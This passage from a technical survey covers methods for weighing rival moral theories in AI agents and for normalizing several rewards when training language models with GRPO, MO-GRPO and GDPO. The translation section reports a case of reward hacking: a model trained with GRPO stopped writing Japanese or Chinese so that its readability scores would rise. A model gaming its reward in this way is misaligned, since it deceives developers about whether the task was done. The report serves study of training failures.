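Without doomsday, the gap between diverting and doing nothing is 2 standard deviations on both theories, so the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. With doomsday, the gap is 4/140.0, or 0.029, standard deviations on utilitarianism and 1/4.50, or 0.222, on deontology. The credence threshold for diverting rises to 0.222/(0.222 + 0.029), or about 0.89. Range normalization does little better, with a threshold of 0.88.

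Averaging over states doesn't remove the problem. If X again varies from 1 to 10 and doomsday is always available, the threshold at X = 5 rises from 0.57 to 0.89. Even if doomsday is available in only one state in a hundred, the threshold is 0.84 in the others. An agent that is only rarely able to cause a catastrophe would therefore give much less weight to utilitarianism in its everyday choices, even though neither theory favors the catastrophe.

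Ecoffet and Lehman argue that the agent could not reliably rule out doomsday by ignoring any action that is worse than another on every theory, because a third theory that favoured doomsday would bring it back into the calculation, however small the credence in that theory. They also reject random dictatorship, which selects a theory by lottery at each step. If the agent had 0.1 per cent credence in a theory that favoured doomsday, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of choosing doomsday within a thousand steps.

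Arrow's theorem suggests that every method has some such defect. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting, unlike variance voting, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives but can violate unanimity.

This evidence comes from four small grid worlds, with two main theories whose values the researchers wrote by hand. They trained each version once and judged the results by eye from plots. Nash voting often failed to converge, and in those cases they chose the plot that seemed closest to an equilibrium. The experiments show that the algorithm runs and that the predicted failures occur, but they provide almost no evidence about how variance voting would work in an agent with thousands of possible actions and learned moral values.

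### What later systems do about the missing scale

According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the field, the idea of combining ethical frameworks has become more popular. The systems that followed Ecoffet and Lehman's handle the lack of a common scale in very different ways.

The system closest to variance voting judges written descriptions of actions. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained three language models on examples meant to represent utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They weighted the three equally and divided each model's scores by their standard deviation. They normalized over only the actions under consideration because they found it difficult to choose a representative set of actions. With just two actions, this method reduces to a majority vote.

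The evaluation was also modest, with three doctoral students in philosophy judging outputs for 40 sample sentences. The utilitarian training examples came from crowdworkers who had rated the well-being of the person described, whereas utilitarianism counts the well-being of everyone affected.

Another approach is to learn the exchange rate from people's judgements, much as Riedener proposes for moral theories. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) first inferred several reward functions from demonstrations by different experts. Their agent then repeatedly asked which of two behaviours was better and used the answers to estimate a weight for each reward function. In a simulated emergency, it learned after 25 questions to rescue everyone and to use as much of the remaining time as it could for its main task, fighting a fire. The method needs someone who can already judge which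 behaviour is better overall, and in these experiments a fixed formula supplied the answers rather than a person.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) compares plans without putting moral theories on a common scale. Stakeholders, such as the system's owners, regulators or the people it affects, choose the theories and rank them by priority, with ties allowed. The system then assesses each plan in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome receives an objection under a theory if, by that theory, another plan could have turned out better and was also better in expectation. For each plan, the system multiplies the number of objections to each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It picks the plan with the lowest total.

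The test case is Hal, a diabetic who could steal insulin from his neighbour Carla. When the system gave equal priority to a theory about Hal's interests and one about Carla's, the best plan scored 0.109. Adding a third theory of equal priority that forbids all stealing raised the score to 0.237, but the plan still involved theft and the expected harm to Hal and Carla did not change. This procedure needs no exchange rate, but it gives an objection the same weight however much better the other outcome was. It also counts each theory's objections separately, so splitting one theory into two similar versions can double its influence.

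In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) prompt a language model to take five moral outlooks in turn and, for each, to divide a total of 1 among the available actions. Every outlook therefore has a fixed sum to distribute, as in Leicht's method. They then merge the five sets of numbers into a reward, using a formula for combining readings from several sensors.

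That formula reduces the weight of any source that conflicts with the others. This makes sense for a sensor, which may be broken, but a moral outlook that disagrees with the other four may be correct. Giving every outlook equal say would protect the dissenting one's influence.

Dubey and colleagues tested the system on two toy tasks. In one, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk and should comfort crying babies without waking sleeping ones. In the other, a car rescues trapped grandmothers while avoiding collisions. Their formula mostly did better than averaging the outlooks, taking a majority vote or using the highest score, but not at keeping the car in its lane. In the milk task, a reward written by hand worked better than the formula. The language model sometimes predicted that moving right would wake a baby but still selected that move. Dubey and colleagues recommend the system only for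 routine, low-stakes uses and have not yet compared its decisions with human moral judgements.

All these systems explicitly assign weights or priorities to moral views. *Dropouts in Confidence*, by Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, instead studies the uncertainty in language models' responses to moral dilemmas. A model's answer can be uncertain even if the model has no credences in rival theories.

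### Credences that depend on the action

Ecoffet and Lehman's agent uses the same credences for every action. Szabo and Modgil argue in *Accounting for Context* (2025) that credences should vary with the circumstances. For example, a robot with little computing power may predict consequences badly, so they would lower its credence in utilitarianism for actions whose value depends on those predictions. They prove that such adjustments can break unanimity under MEC.

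In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. It has credence 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which evaluates each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level version that uses simple rules where it has them. Both theories assign more value to saving the insulin. But the two-level theory has a rule about saving lives, so its verdict on the patient doesn't depend on difficult predictions and keeps its full weight. The robot cuts the weight of the other three verdicts to a tenth, then rescales the credences for each action to sum to 1.

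| | Credence for insulin | Value of insulin | Credence for patient | Value of patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot therefore saves the patient, although both theories favour the insulin. Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a mistake and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a lower admission rate than men overall, although most departments showed no such bias against them. A larger share of the women than of the men had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

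The reversal depends on where each theory's zero is. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's values leaves it unchanged on an interval scale, but the insulin then scores 1 and the patient 0. Adding a constant to a theory's values normally doesn't affect how MEC ranks actions, but it does here because the two-level theory has credence 0.4 for one action and 0.87 for the other. Centring each theory's values on zero, as variance voting does, restores unanimity when there are only two actions, but not always with more.

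The adjustment also seems to treat uncertainty about the facts as uncertainty about which moral theory is true. A robot that can't tell how long the blockade will last should be less sure how much good the insulin will do, but this gives it no reason to think utilitarianism less likely to be true. MEC already handles uncertainty about the facts by averaging over possible outcomes.

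## Normalizing several rewards when training language models

Developers of language models have a scaling problem much like the one between moral theories. They usually want several things from a model, such as answers that are correct, short and in the right format, and they score each with its own reward function. A reward function can be a rule, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a second neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to training methods, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers combined rule-based rewards with a reward for not mixing languages. The units of such rewards are often arbitrary, but training requires a single number for each answer.

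### From scores to advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a popular way to turn rewards into training. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 16. Each reward function scores every answer, and the algorithm adds up an answer's scores to get a total, r. The answer's advantage is

A = (r − mean of r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

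The algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the larger the adjustment. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a second network to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which is simpler and takes less computation.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts the total on a standard scale but doesn't correct the balance between the rewards that make it up. Suppose a model has written four translations, and one reward scores accuracy from 0 to 1 while another scores readability from 0 to 10. The table uses this invented example to compare GRPO with a method that normalizes each reward before adding them. The standard deviations use a divisor of one less than the number of translations, as is usual for small samples.

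| | Accuracy | Readability | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 4 | −0.27 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.8 | 6 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| C | 0.3 | 8 | 1.06 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.4 | 2 | −1.26 | −1.84 |

Adding the rewards before normalizing them pushes the model hardest towards C, the least accurate translation, and away from A, the most accurate. Normalizing first favours B, which does well on both accuracy and readability. Scoring readability on a ten-point scale made it count ten times as much as accuracy, which the developer may never have intended.

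### MO-GRPO and its two theorems

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) propose normalizing each reward before adding the rewards together. For each reward, their method subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. They compare it with GRPO on how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage.

Under GRPO, the correlation for reward i is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σᵢ × σ)

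Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ, so a reward's influence is proportional to its standard deviation.

Under MO-GRPO, the correlation is

(1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y)

K is the number of rewards, Zᵢ is the sum of reward i's correlations with the others, and Y is the sum of all the Zᵢ. Each reward's correlation with the advantage no longer depends on the standard deviations, and if the rewards are uncorrelated, it is 1/√K for every reward. Both theorems assume a very large group, and in small groups the correlations vary from prompt to prompt.

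Ichihara and colleagues illustrate the difference with two uncorrelated rewards that have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their total has a standard deviation of √26, or 5.10. Under GRPO, the rewards' correlations with the total are 1/5.10 = 0.20 and 5/5.10 = 0.98, so the first reward has almost no influence on training. Under MO-GRPO, both correlations are 1/√2, or 0.71.

With two rewards, MO-GRPO gives each the same correlation with the sum of the normalized rewards, even when the two are related. This correlation is √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. With three or more, a reward that is positively correlated with the others has a higher correlation with the sum than one that is uncorrelated with them.

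Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it changes nothing under MO-GRPO, as with the methods for moral theories. Under GRPO, rescaling one reward can change which of two answers the training favours.

### How this compares with equal say

MO-GRPO uses the same formula as variance voting with equal credence in every theory. It is a narrow normalization because it sets a new exchange rate between the rewards for each prompt. The measure over options is the model's probability of writing each answer, so it changes during training.

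The correlations also correspond closely to equal say in its voting-power form, which equalizes what each theory can expect to gain from a little extra credence. Suppose one training step multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + ηA, where η is a small number. This idealizes real training, in which changing one answer's probability affects others too. The average of reward i then rises by

η × Cov(Rᵢ, A)

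Dividing this by σᵢ gives the gain in standard deviations of reward i, which is proportional to the correlation between Rᵢ and A. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 5, a GRPO step raises the first reward by 0.20 standard deviations for every 0.98 by which it raises the second. An MO-GRPO step raises both equally, but, as in the voting-power argument, only when the gains are measured on the normalized scale.

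The reasons for wanting equal gains are different, though. Someone torn between two moral theories is unsure which is true, whereas a developer who rewards both accuracy and readability wants both, perhaps one much more than the other. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another. They suggest multiplying each normalized reward by a weight, as MEC does with credences, but leave the choice of weights to future work.

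### Fifty levers and a translator

Ichihara and colleagues first tested their method on a multi-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payoffs. Their version had 50 levers and three rewards. Each reward was the lever's true value plus random noise, with standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also included a small negative multiple of the first. MO-GRPO found good levers faster than GRPO, which learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

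This test favours normalization, because nearly all the variation in the first reward is noise. The reward definitions imply that the true differences between levers are about 0.3 times the noise in GRPO's total and about 2.3 times the noise in MO-GRPO's. Dividing by the standard deviation is useful when spread is mostly noise, but a moral theory's spread is part of its content, so the bandit result gives little support to variance voting.

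The translation experiments are more realistic. Three small language models learned to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, estimates how close a translation's meaning is to that of a human translation, and the other, jReadability, measures how easy a Japanese text is to read. On the test sentences, the readability scores varied 2 to 3.5 times as much as the BLEURT scores. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in the training, compared the trained models' translations with those of the untrained model.

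| | BLEURT | jReadability | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina, untrained | 0.66 | 0.70 | |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

With GRPO, Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. Given a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives, it returned a simpler version in English. This scored 0.99 for readability, because it contained no hard Japanese words, and 0.57 on BLEURT. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The model trained with MO-GRPO wrote a slightly clumsy Japanese sentence that scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

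The same thing happened with Chinese. After GRPO training, 68.7 per cent of Llama's translations were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7 per cent before training and 5.6 per cent with MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues also repaired the reward by adding a heavy penalty for text in the wrong language. The share of translations not in Chinese then fell to 1.2 per cent with GRPO and 0.6 per cent with MO-GRPO, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained models' translations to the untrained model's 71.5 and 74.0 per cent of the time, respectively. Most of the benefit of normalization in this task therefore came from limiting the damage done by a faulty reward.

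A third experiment combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference text. GRPO raised the first reward at the expense of the second, while MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues call this the best outcome when two important rewards conflict, though one could also say that the model learned almost nothing. If two rewards have a correlation of −0.8, each has a correlation of only 0.32 with the MO-GRPO advantage, and if their correlation is −1, the advantages are all zero.

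These benefits may not require normalizing per prompt. Ichihara and colleagues also tried estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from an older set of translations, and using those figures throughout training. This method, which is closer to a broad normalization, also prevented reward hacking and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group, but warn that fixed figures could cause trouble when different kinds of text have different averages and spreads. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which describes the training of a medical model, uses fixed figures because averages recalculated during training shift as the model changes and make learning unstable.

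### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reached nearly the same method from a different starting point. They work at the chip company NVIDIA, and their method's full name is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It has four steps:

1. Score each of the group's answers with every reward function.
2. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
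3. Multiply each result by a weight, if the rewards differ in importance, and add them up.
4. Normalize these sums again over the whole batch, which contains the answers to hundreds of prompts.

The first three steps amount to a weighted MO-GRPO. The fourth keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Training sometimes failed without this step.

Liu and colleagues were concerned more with a loss of information than with differences in scale. In their simplest example, a model writes two answers and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, the advantages are the same, because the difference in total reward doubles but so does the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41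 and 1.41 in the second, so an answer that is better in two ways is reinforced more strongly.

Liu and colleagues add an example in which two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would not, but it does when the rewards have equal weights. Each answer's normalized scores on the two rewards are nonzero, but they are equal and opposite because every answer that earns one reward misses the other, so they sum to zero.

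In other cases, GDPO can still distinguish between answers with equal totals. A plain-language summary of *GDPO* for the 2026 ICML conference notes that GRPO may give the same score to an accurate but wordy answer and a brief but wrong one. Suppose one of four answers is correct but long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and long. GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the correct answer and 0.37 to each of the short ones. It favours the correct answer only because correctness was rarer than brevity in this group. If two answers had been correct and only one short, it would have favoured the short one.

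GRPO also has trouble when rewards conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that the total reward may then hardly vary within a group, so dividing by its standard deviation turns tiny differences into large advantages. GDPO's last division uses the standard deviation of the whole batch, so small differences within a group stay small.

### Tool calling and mathematics

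Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, such as a weather service, in the correct format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the reward for choosing the right tools and settings ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
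| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better each time, though its lead was small for the larger model. The version in the third row only subtracts the mean and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a method some developers use, including those of DeepSeek-V3.2. It never learned the format in this test, probably because the format reward's range is only a sixth of the other's, so differences in format remained small. Ordinary GRPO adds up the same unequal rewards, but if four answers are equally wrong and differ only in format, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference to full size.

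In the mathematics tests, models received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult American competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
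| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods made answers much shorter and reduced accuracy on AIME, but GDPO reduced it less. With the smallest model, GRPO's training accuracy began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO holds for length but not for accuracy. They tested three models on five sets of problems, and GDPO gave fewer overlong answers in all 15 combinations. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four. GRPO led by 0.2 points on MATH and 0.5 on Olympiad problems with the 7B model, and by 0.9 on AMC and 0.5 on Minerva with Qwen3. Many of GDPO's leads in accuracy were also small. Its leads of 2.9 and 2.3 points on AIME amount to less than one problem each, because the set has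 only 30 problems.

The rarity of overlong answers may explain GDPO's advantage on length. Unequal scales can't, because both rewards were 0 or 1. Once nearly all answers are short, a typical group of 16 might contain one overlong answer. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation makes the gap between that answer and the others 4.0, while the gap between right and wrong answers is 1.9 if half are right. Under GRPO the two gaps are equal. GDPO therefore gives more weight to a rule that is rarely violated, just as variance normalization gives more weight to a moral prohibition that few options violate.

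A coding test with three rewards had a similar result. With rewards only for passing test cases and for brevity, GDPO's programs passed more test cases than GRPO's on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. When a reward for code that runs without errors was added, the two methods passed about the same number of test cases, but GDPO did better on length and errors.

### Why changing the weights did little

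Developers usually care more about correctness than length. Liu and colleagues first tried to reflect this by giving the length reward a smaller weight when training the 7B model, but this barely worked. They then changed the reward itself so that it rewarded short answers only when they were also correct. The table shows GDPO's results on AIME.

| Weight of length reward | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Over the limit | Accuracy, paid only if correct | Over the limit |
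|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Halving the weight on the length reward moved accuracy by less than a point, and even at a quarter of the original weight the model kept 96 per cent of its answers within the length limit. Liu and colleagues explain that length is much easier to improve than correctness. Any model can learn to stop early, so training improves length first, whatever the weight. Giving two rewards equal influence on the training signal therefore does not give them equal influence on the model's behavior.

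Rewarding brevity only in correct answers had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's 55.4, and 12.3 per cent of answers were too long, compared with 85.6 per cent before training. The ordinary reward gives a short wrong answer as much as a long correct one, but the new reward gives it nothing, so the model can't raise its reward by stopping early with a wrong answer. With GRPO, the same change raised accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent but left 29.2 per cent of answers over the limit.

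Liu and colleagues also report that changing the weights has more predictable effects once the reward has this condition. With GRPO, the share of overlong AIME answers rose steadily to 51.2 per cent as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25. With GDPO, nearly all of the change came as the weight fell from 1 to 0.75.

Weights can matter more when it is hard to satisfy either reward without giving up some of the other. In *DECOMPOSER*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used GDPO to train a model that turns recorded notes into a computer program for playing the music. One reward was for reproducing the notes and the other for readable code. A larger weight on readability made the programs more readable but less accurate. They chose weights of 1 for the notes and 0.5 for readability, because higher weights on readability reduced accuracy too much.

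### Uptake in 2026

Researchers quickly adopted methods that normalize each reward separately. GDPO was soon available in three open-source training libraries, NVIDIA's NeMo RL, Hugging Face's TRL and verl. *C-MORAL* (2026) applies it to designing molecules, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies it to an agent that searches for information. *AesCode* (2026) uses it to combine seven rewards for code that produces attractive designs. *SteerablePlex* (2026) trains a model for spoken conversation, with extra rewards for taking turns so that the model doesn't complete its task by talking over the other person. By June, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) called GDPO the state of the art for training on several rewards, at least among methods that don't assign credit to each turn of a conversation.

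Most of these projects adopted GDPO without testing how much it helped. Two independent groups that did test it got very different results. Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (*BalCapRL*, 2026) trained a model to describe images, rewarding accuracy, completeness and good writing. When they replaced separate normalization with GRPO's method, which adds the rewards before normalizing, the model became worse than it had been before any training.

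| | Untrained | Separate normalization | Adding first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCScore (correct and complete) | 43.3 | 52.0 | 38.0 |
| CaptionQA (useful for answering questions) | 70.0 | 75.0 | 67.0 |
| CapArena (preferred in comparisons) | −34.0 | −12.0 | −71.8 |

The other test, in *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), was on image generation and combined a reward for following the user's instructions with one for visual appeal. Training the FLUX.1-dev model on either reward alone made it worse on the other. Training on both with GDPO raised the score for following instructions by 10.5 per cent and the score for visual appeal by 3.5 per cent. But a judge model preferred GDPO's images to those from a model trained on a plain weighted sum of the rewards only 51.3 per cent of the time, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

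These results can be reconciled if normalization helps mainly by avoiding a bad scale. Apple's comparison run added three rewards with equal weights and went badly wrong. A sum with suitable fixed weights may do almost as well as GDPO, as Ichihara and colleagues also found when they fixed the scale in advance. But finding those weights takes trial and error, and Ban and colleagues say it is extremely hard when the rewards behave very differently. Most of the evidence on language models comes from small ones, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

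Other researchers have begun to modify the method. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) normalizes a main and a secondary reward separately, then prevents the secondary reward from lifting an answer that scores poorly on the main reward above one that scores well on it. *GD²PO* (2026) adds a filter for conflicts between rewards and tests it on helpfulness, harmlessness and tool calling. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking recommendations, uses range normalization within each group, then combines the rewards with a geometric mean so that a high score on one goal can't easily make up for a very low score on another. Some users have given up on separate normalization. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about this kind of training, Verma (2026) titles the chapter on GDPO "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

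## Where reward normalization goes wrong

Variance voting and the per-reward methods for training language models use the same formula, so objections to one may apply to the other. Their parts correspond like this:

| Moral uncertainty | Training on several rewards |
|---|---|
| Moral theory | Reward function |
| Credence in a theory | Weight on a reward |
| Option | Sampled answer |
| Narrow normalization, over the options available now | Mean and standard deviation over the answers to one prompt |
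| Broad normalization, over all the options one might face | Mean and standard deviation over a whole batch or dataset |

The analogy breaks down at the last step, when the normalized values are used. MEC picks the option with the highest total, however small its lead, so someone who believes a single moral theory can halve its values in some situations without changing any choice. Training uses the size of every advantage, and the updates from all prompts change one shared model. Halving the advantages on some prompts makes the model learn less from them, so the choice of statistic matters in training even with only one reward.

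### Prompts where little is at stake

Suppose a model writes four answers to each of two prompts. The answers to a request for a birthday greeting score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. The answers to a question about a drug overdose score 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, because the worst could kill someone. If the developer divides by each prompt's own standard deviation, the advantages are −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16 for both prompts. Training then pushes the model towards a slightly better greeting as hard as it pushes it away from lethal advice. If the developer used the same standard deviation for both prompts, the advantages for the overdose question would be 30 times as large as those for the greeting. Narrow normalization has the same fault when it treats a white lie as seriously as a grave one.

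*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this normalization changes a developer's weights. If a reward has weight w and its standard deviation on a prompt is σ, GDPO in effect gives it the weight w/σ on that prompt. This hardly matters for rewards of 0 or 1 in small groups. With four answers, σ is either 0.50 or 0.58, unless all the scores are equal and the reward has no effect. With 16 answers, σ ranges from 0.25 to 0.52.

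Rewards on a continuous scale can have a much smaller σ. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers that earned it. If all four answers also had the right format, the format reward was constant and GDPO scaled these small differences in the length reward up to a standard deviation of 1. Olaleye and colleagues suggest this is one reason GDPO earned less training reward than their own method with three or four rewards, but they didn't test it separately.

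In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested training without the division. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 user prompts, using a reward model to score the quality of its answers. In some runs they multiplied the quality score by a measure of how much an answer differed from the others in wording or meaning. The table shows results with the division and then without it. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments, and the last column counts answers with distinct meanings.

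| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Eight of the nine figures improved, and the fall in the ninth was well within its margin of error. Li and colleagues found little effect in mathematics, where answers were either right or wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a similar result. A small model scored 52.9 and 54.4 per cent on school mathematics in two runs without the division, compared with 52.6 per cent in a standard run, though the variant also changed how the training handled length. The division can even be necessary. When Liu and colleagues removed it, their model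 never learned the required format.

### Signal and noise

Li and colleagues explain their result by errors in the reward model. They write each score as

r = f + ε

where f is the answer's true quality and ε is an error with variance τ². The variance of the scores on a prompt is then about Var(f) + τ², and the standard deviation doesn't show how much of it comes from each source.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on two prompts, while true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.05 on the second. After division, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.20 on the first prompt and 0.97 on the second. The second prompt's update is as large as the first prompt's, but almost all of it is random. Without the division, the second prompt's update would be about a fifth as large as the first's.

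When a reward has a wide spread because it is noisy, dividing it by its standard deviation helps, as it did in MO-GRPO's test with 50 levers. Even then, the resulting weights are only roughly right. If two rewards measure the same thing and one has ten times the error, the most accurate weighted average gives the noisier reward a hundredth of the other's weight. Dividing by the standard deviations gives it about a tenth, assuming that error makes up most of the spread in both.

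Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied the problem in agents that act over several turns. They sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured how much of each update came from rewards and how much from regularization (the terms that keep a model's outputs varied and close to those of its starting version). The reward-driven part grew steadily with the variance, while the part from regularization was about the same in every group. Prompts with almost no variance still produced substantial reward-driven updates, which carried hardly any useful information. They also show that when advantages only subtract the mean, the reward-driven part of an update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. Also dividing the advantages by that standard deviation stops this limit from falling with the variance, so a prompt with almost no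 reward variance can produce as large an update as any other.

They connect weak signals to what they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning looks varied but barely depends on the question. Their remedy is to train only on the prompts with the highest reward variance, which improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. This filter also relies on variance, so it would keep a prompt whose rewards varied only because of noise.

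Low variance can also be a reason for a larger update. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, a reward of 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p). Ge and colleagues prove that this variance limits the curvature of the training objective for that question, which is how quickly the objective's slope changes as the model changes. Where the slope changes slowly, a longer step is safe, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the step. For example, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.1 for one it gets right 1 per cent of the time, so the division scales up the second step about five times as much as the first. Dividing by the standard deviation likewise strengthens moral prohibitions that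 few options break.

They prove that GRPO has a better guaranteed rate of progress than the same method without the division if the average standard deviation is below 0.4, which is the standard deviation for a question with an 80 per cent success rate. The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, that the algorithm knows the exact slope and that learning one question doesn't interfere with learning another. In their experiments on mathematics, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation worked best for models with 1.5 billion parameters. For models with 7 billion, the results of dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation, dividing by a global figure and not dividing at all showed no statistically significant difference.

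These findings are consistent if the meaning of low variance depends on how answers are scored. When a program checks answers exactly, low variance means that success or failure is rare, and a rare success is worth learning from. When a reward model gives every answer nearly the same score, the differences may be mostly error. The argument about step size concerns how fast a model can safely learn, so it has no counterpart in moral uncertainty. A developer can accept that argument without believing that rewards should have equal influence.

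### Rewards that overlap

Equal variance doesn't give rewards equal influence if some of them measure the same thing. Suppose a developer normalizes three rewards, and two are identical while the third is uncorrelated with them. Each of the identical rewards has a correlation of 2/√5 (about 0.89) with the summed advantage, while the third has a correlation of 1/√5 (about 0.45). The duplicated reward has twice the influence of the other because the sum counts it twice.

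The same would happen to someone who gave a credence of one third each to Kantianism and two nearly identical versions of utilitarianism. But if her credence in utilitarianism is 0.5, she should give each version 0.25, and every correlation is then 0.71. Credences have to sum to 1, so she can't add a new version of a theory without lowering her credence in something else. A developer can add a reward without lowering the weights of the others.

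It's easy to create overlapping rewards by accident. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs using seven rewards. These included rewards for valid syntax, compiling, running without errors and passing every test, and a program must earn each of these before it can earn the next.

CorrGRPO changes only GRPO's divisor, the standard deviation of the total reward. The square of that number is the sum of all the rewards' variances and covariances, so a reward with large numbers dominates it. CorrGRPO uses correlations instead:

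A = (r − mean of r in the group) / √(sum of all entries in the correlation matrix)

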